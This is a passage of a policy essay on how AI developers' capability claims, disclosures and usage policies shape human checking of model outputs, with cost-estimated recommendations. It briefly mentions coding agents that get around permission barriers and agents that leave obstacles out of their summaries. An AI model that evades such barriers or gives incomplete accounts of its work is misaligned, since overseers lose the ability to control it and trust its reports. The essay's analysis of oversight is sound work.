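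This line is a poor guide to which statements weaken checking. The law tolerates puffery on the assumption that people discount it, but the AutonoDrive material changed drivers' expectations partly through photographs and tone of voice. Lai and Tan found that even unimpressive numbers can increase reliance.

Under US law, whether an advertisement is misleading depends on the overall impression it gives, so a correction in small print may not make a misleading headline lawful. But the law does not require a company to measure that impression before publishing, so a developer could comply with it and still leave the people checking its product with a badly mistaken view of it.

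### What developers have promised

Developers' own commitments go further than the law in some places. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would publicly report their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The promise was voluntary, and each company could decide how to measure a limitation and where to report it, so a sentence deep in a system card could be enough.

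The same companies have been more specific about what their customers must do. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy required a qualified professional to review consumer-facing advice and decisions in fields such as law and healthcare before anyone relied on them. OpenAI's October 2025 policies barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review, and from providing tailored legal or medical advice without involving a licensed professional. Google's December 2024 policy required humans to supervise automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment.

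Anthropic's rule was the clearest about the reviewer's qualifications and when the review had to happen. None of the three rules set an error rate above which review was essential or described what an adequate review involved, so a customer could comply by having a doctor approve each answer after a five-second glance.

These policies strengthen the case for holding developers responsible for their claims. A company that requires professional review in those fields has acknowledged that its model's output is not safe enough without it. If the company then tells people in a launch post that they can rely on the model's decisions, as OpenAI did in its Lithuanian post for GPT-6 Astra, it weakens a safeguard that its own policy requires.

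Developers have sometimes done better than the written commitments. OpenAI disclosed the problem of unmentioned obstacles in its launch post for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The company Pieces made a more precise promise about accuracy figures than any of the White House commitments, but it did so only to settle with Texas.

### Warning the public about stronger models

A developer sometimes has to announce that its model has become more capable in a dangerous way. If a new model can break into well-defended company networks, security teams need to know so that they can prepare, and voters and legislators so that they can decide what to allow. But the warning is also a capability claim, and an accountant who reads it may conclude that a model that can defeat expert defenders must be able to handle a tax return.

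Vafa and colleagues found that people generalise from one success to other tasks, often wrongly. The warning may also help sales, so readers have reason to wonder why the company is publicising it.

Public silence would be worse, because if the developer told only the government, the companies at risk would not know to strengthen their defences. Understating the model's abilities could also weaken oversight directly, because a supervisor who believes a coding agent cannot get around a permission barrier has no reason to look for signs that it did.

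Much of the conflict comes from treating capability and reliability as the same thing. A model that breaks into a certain kind of network on 10% of attempts can warrant both an urgent warning and a recommendation not to rely on it. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. A user who gives the model 20 tasks of similar difficulty and needs every one done correctly should expect it to fail on 18.

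An attacker can usually tell which attempt worked and needs only one to work, but a lawyer with 20 memos may not know which are wrong. In a good warning, the developer would therefore give the success rate per attempt, the number and cost of the attempts, and the safeguards in place during the test. The developer would also state that the result does not measure how often the model is right at ordinary work, and cite figures that do.

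This would not remove the conflict entirely. News reports will shorten the warning, and many people will read only that the model outwitted experts. A success rate of 10% may also reassure people who do not think about repeated attempts. Some details could help attackers, so the developer may have to give them only to defenders. Even so, a developer that withheld or softened a warning to keep its customers careful would be putting other people at greater risk.

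### What developers should do, and what it would cost

**Developers should publish error rates by task.** A rate for "legal work" is of little use to someone reviewing a memo on foreign case law. Developers should also state whether each rate counts statements, answers or whole documents, and which errors it leaves out. Measuring a rate of about 3% to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes roughly 1,100 graded outputs. If expert grading costs $25 per output, a developer could cover 20 tasks for about $560,000.

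A large company may be able to afford that, though it would have to repeat much of the work with each new model. If the developer doesn't do this testing, customers have to do more of it themselves. In the $200 example, a user spent $595 to test one tool on one kind of task, so 1,000 users doing the same would together spend more than the developer would spend testing all 20 tasks. A small developer that cannot afford 20 measurements could test three tasks and advertise only those.

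People may also check less carefully when published error rates make them expect few errors, and figures for some tasks may lead them to trust the system more on other tasks. A developer should therefore list the important tasks it has not tested beside the ones it has.

**Developers should state the test conditions beside every headline score.** Microsoft, for example, could report that its system correctly diagnosed 83% of difficult simulated cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with references. Such a sentence is easy to write, but it is less exciting than a claim to have beaten doctors. A developer that adopts the practice alone may lose attention to competitors that do not, which is a good reason for regulators or an industry standard to require it. The conditions should also include the settings customers will get, because buyers can infer little about a cheaper configuration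 from an expensive one's score.

**Developers should tell people what to check.** For the legal tool that was weak on foreign case law, checking only the answers on that subject took little more than half the work of checking everything. Advice should name an action as well as a weakness. If an agent sometimes leaves obstacles out of its summary, for example, the developer might advise people to open the output files and confirm that the agent used each input.

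Such guidance goes out of date when the model changes, so somebody has to retest the model and rewrite the guidance. It can also draw attention away from undiscovered errors. Occasionally checking outputs it doesn't flag would help and take little effort. Company lawyers may object that a published list of failures gives claimants evidence, but under the new EU directive, a court could order the company to disclose its test results anyway.

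**Developers should write claims that deployers can pass on unchanged.** A hospital manager preparing a training session will shorten a technical document, and is likely to cut the qualifications first. The developer could supply a short statement for staff that includes the task, the error rate, the test conditions and the recommended check. It should mean the same in every language, unlike OpenAI's posts for GPT-6 Astra in Lithuanian and Hindi. Deployers would lose some freedom to adapt the message, but they should still add their own test results, labeled as theirs.

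Before publishing an announcement, developers should test what readers understand from it. They should ask readers to predict how often the system will fail on particular tasks, including some that the announcement does not mention, and compare the answers with the measured rates. Asking only whether readers know they must check the output is not enough, because the AutonoDrive drivers would have passed that test. Developers should also test people who see only the headline, since many real readers will see only that.

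The developer should test how well readers check outputs, as well as what they believe, by giving them a set of outputs containing known errors and letting them open the sources. One group would first read the draft announcement, and another would first read a plain description of the same model. With about 100 people in each group, the developer would have a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference in the share who missed a particular error. At $50 per person, the test would cost about $10,000, although doctors or lawyers would cost more. If the people who read the announcement opened fewer sources and missed more errors, the developer should rewrite the announcement before launch.
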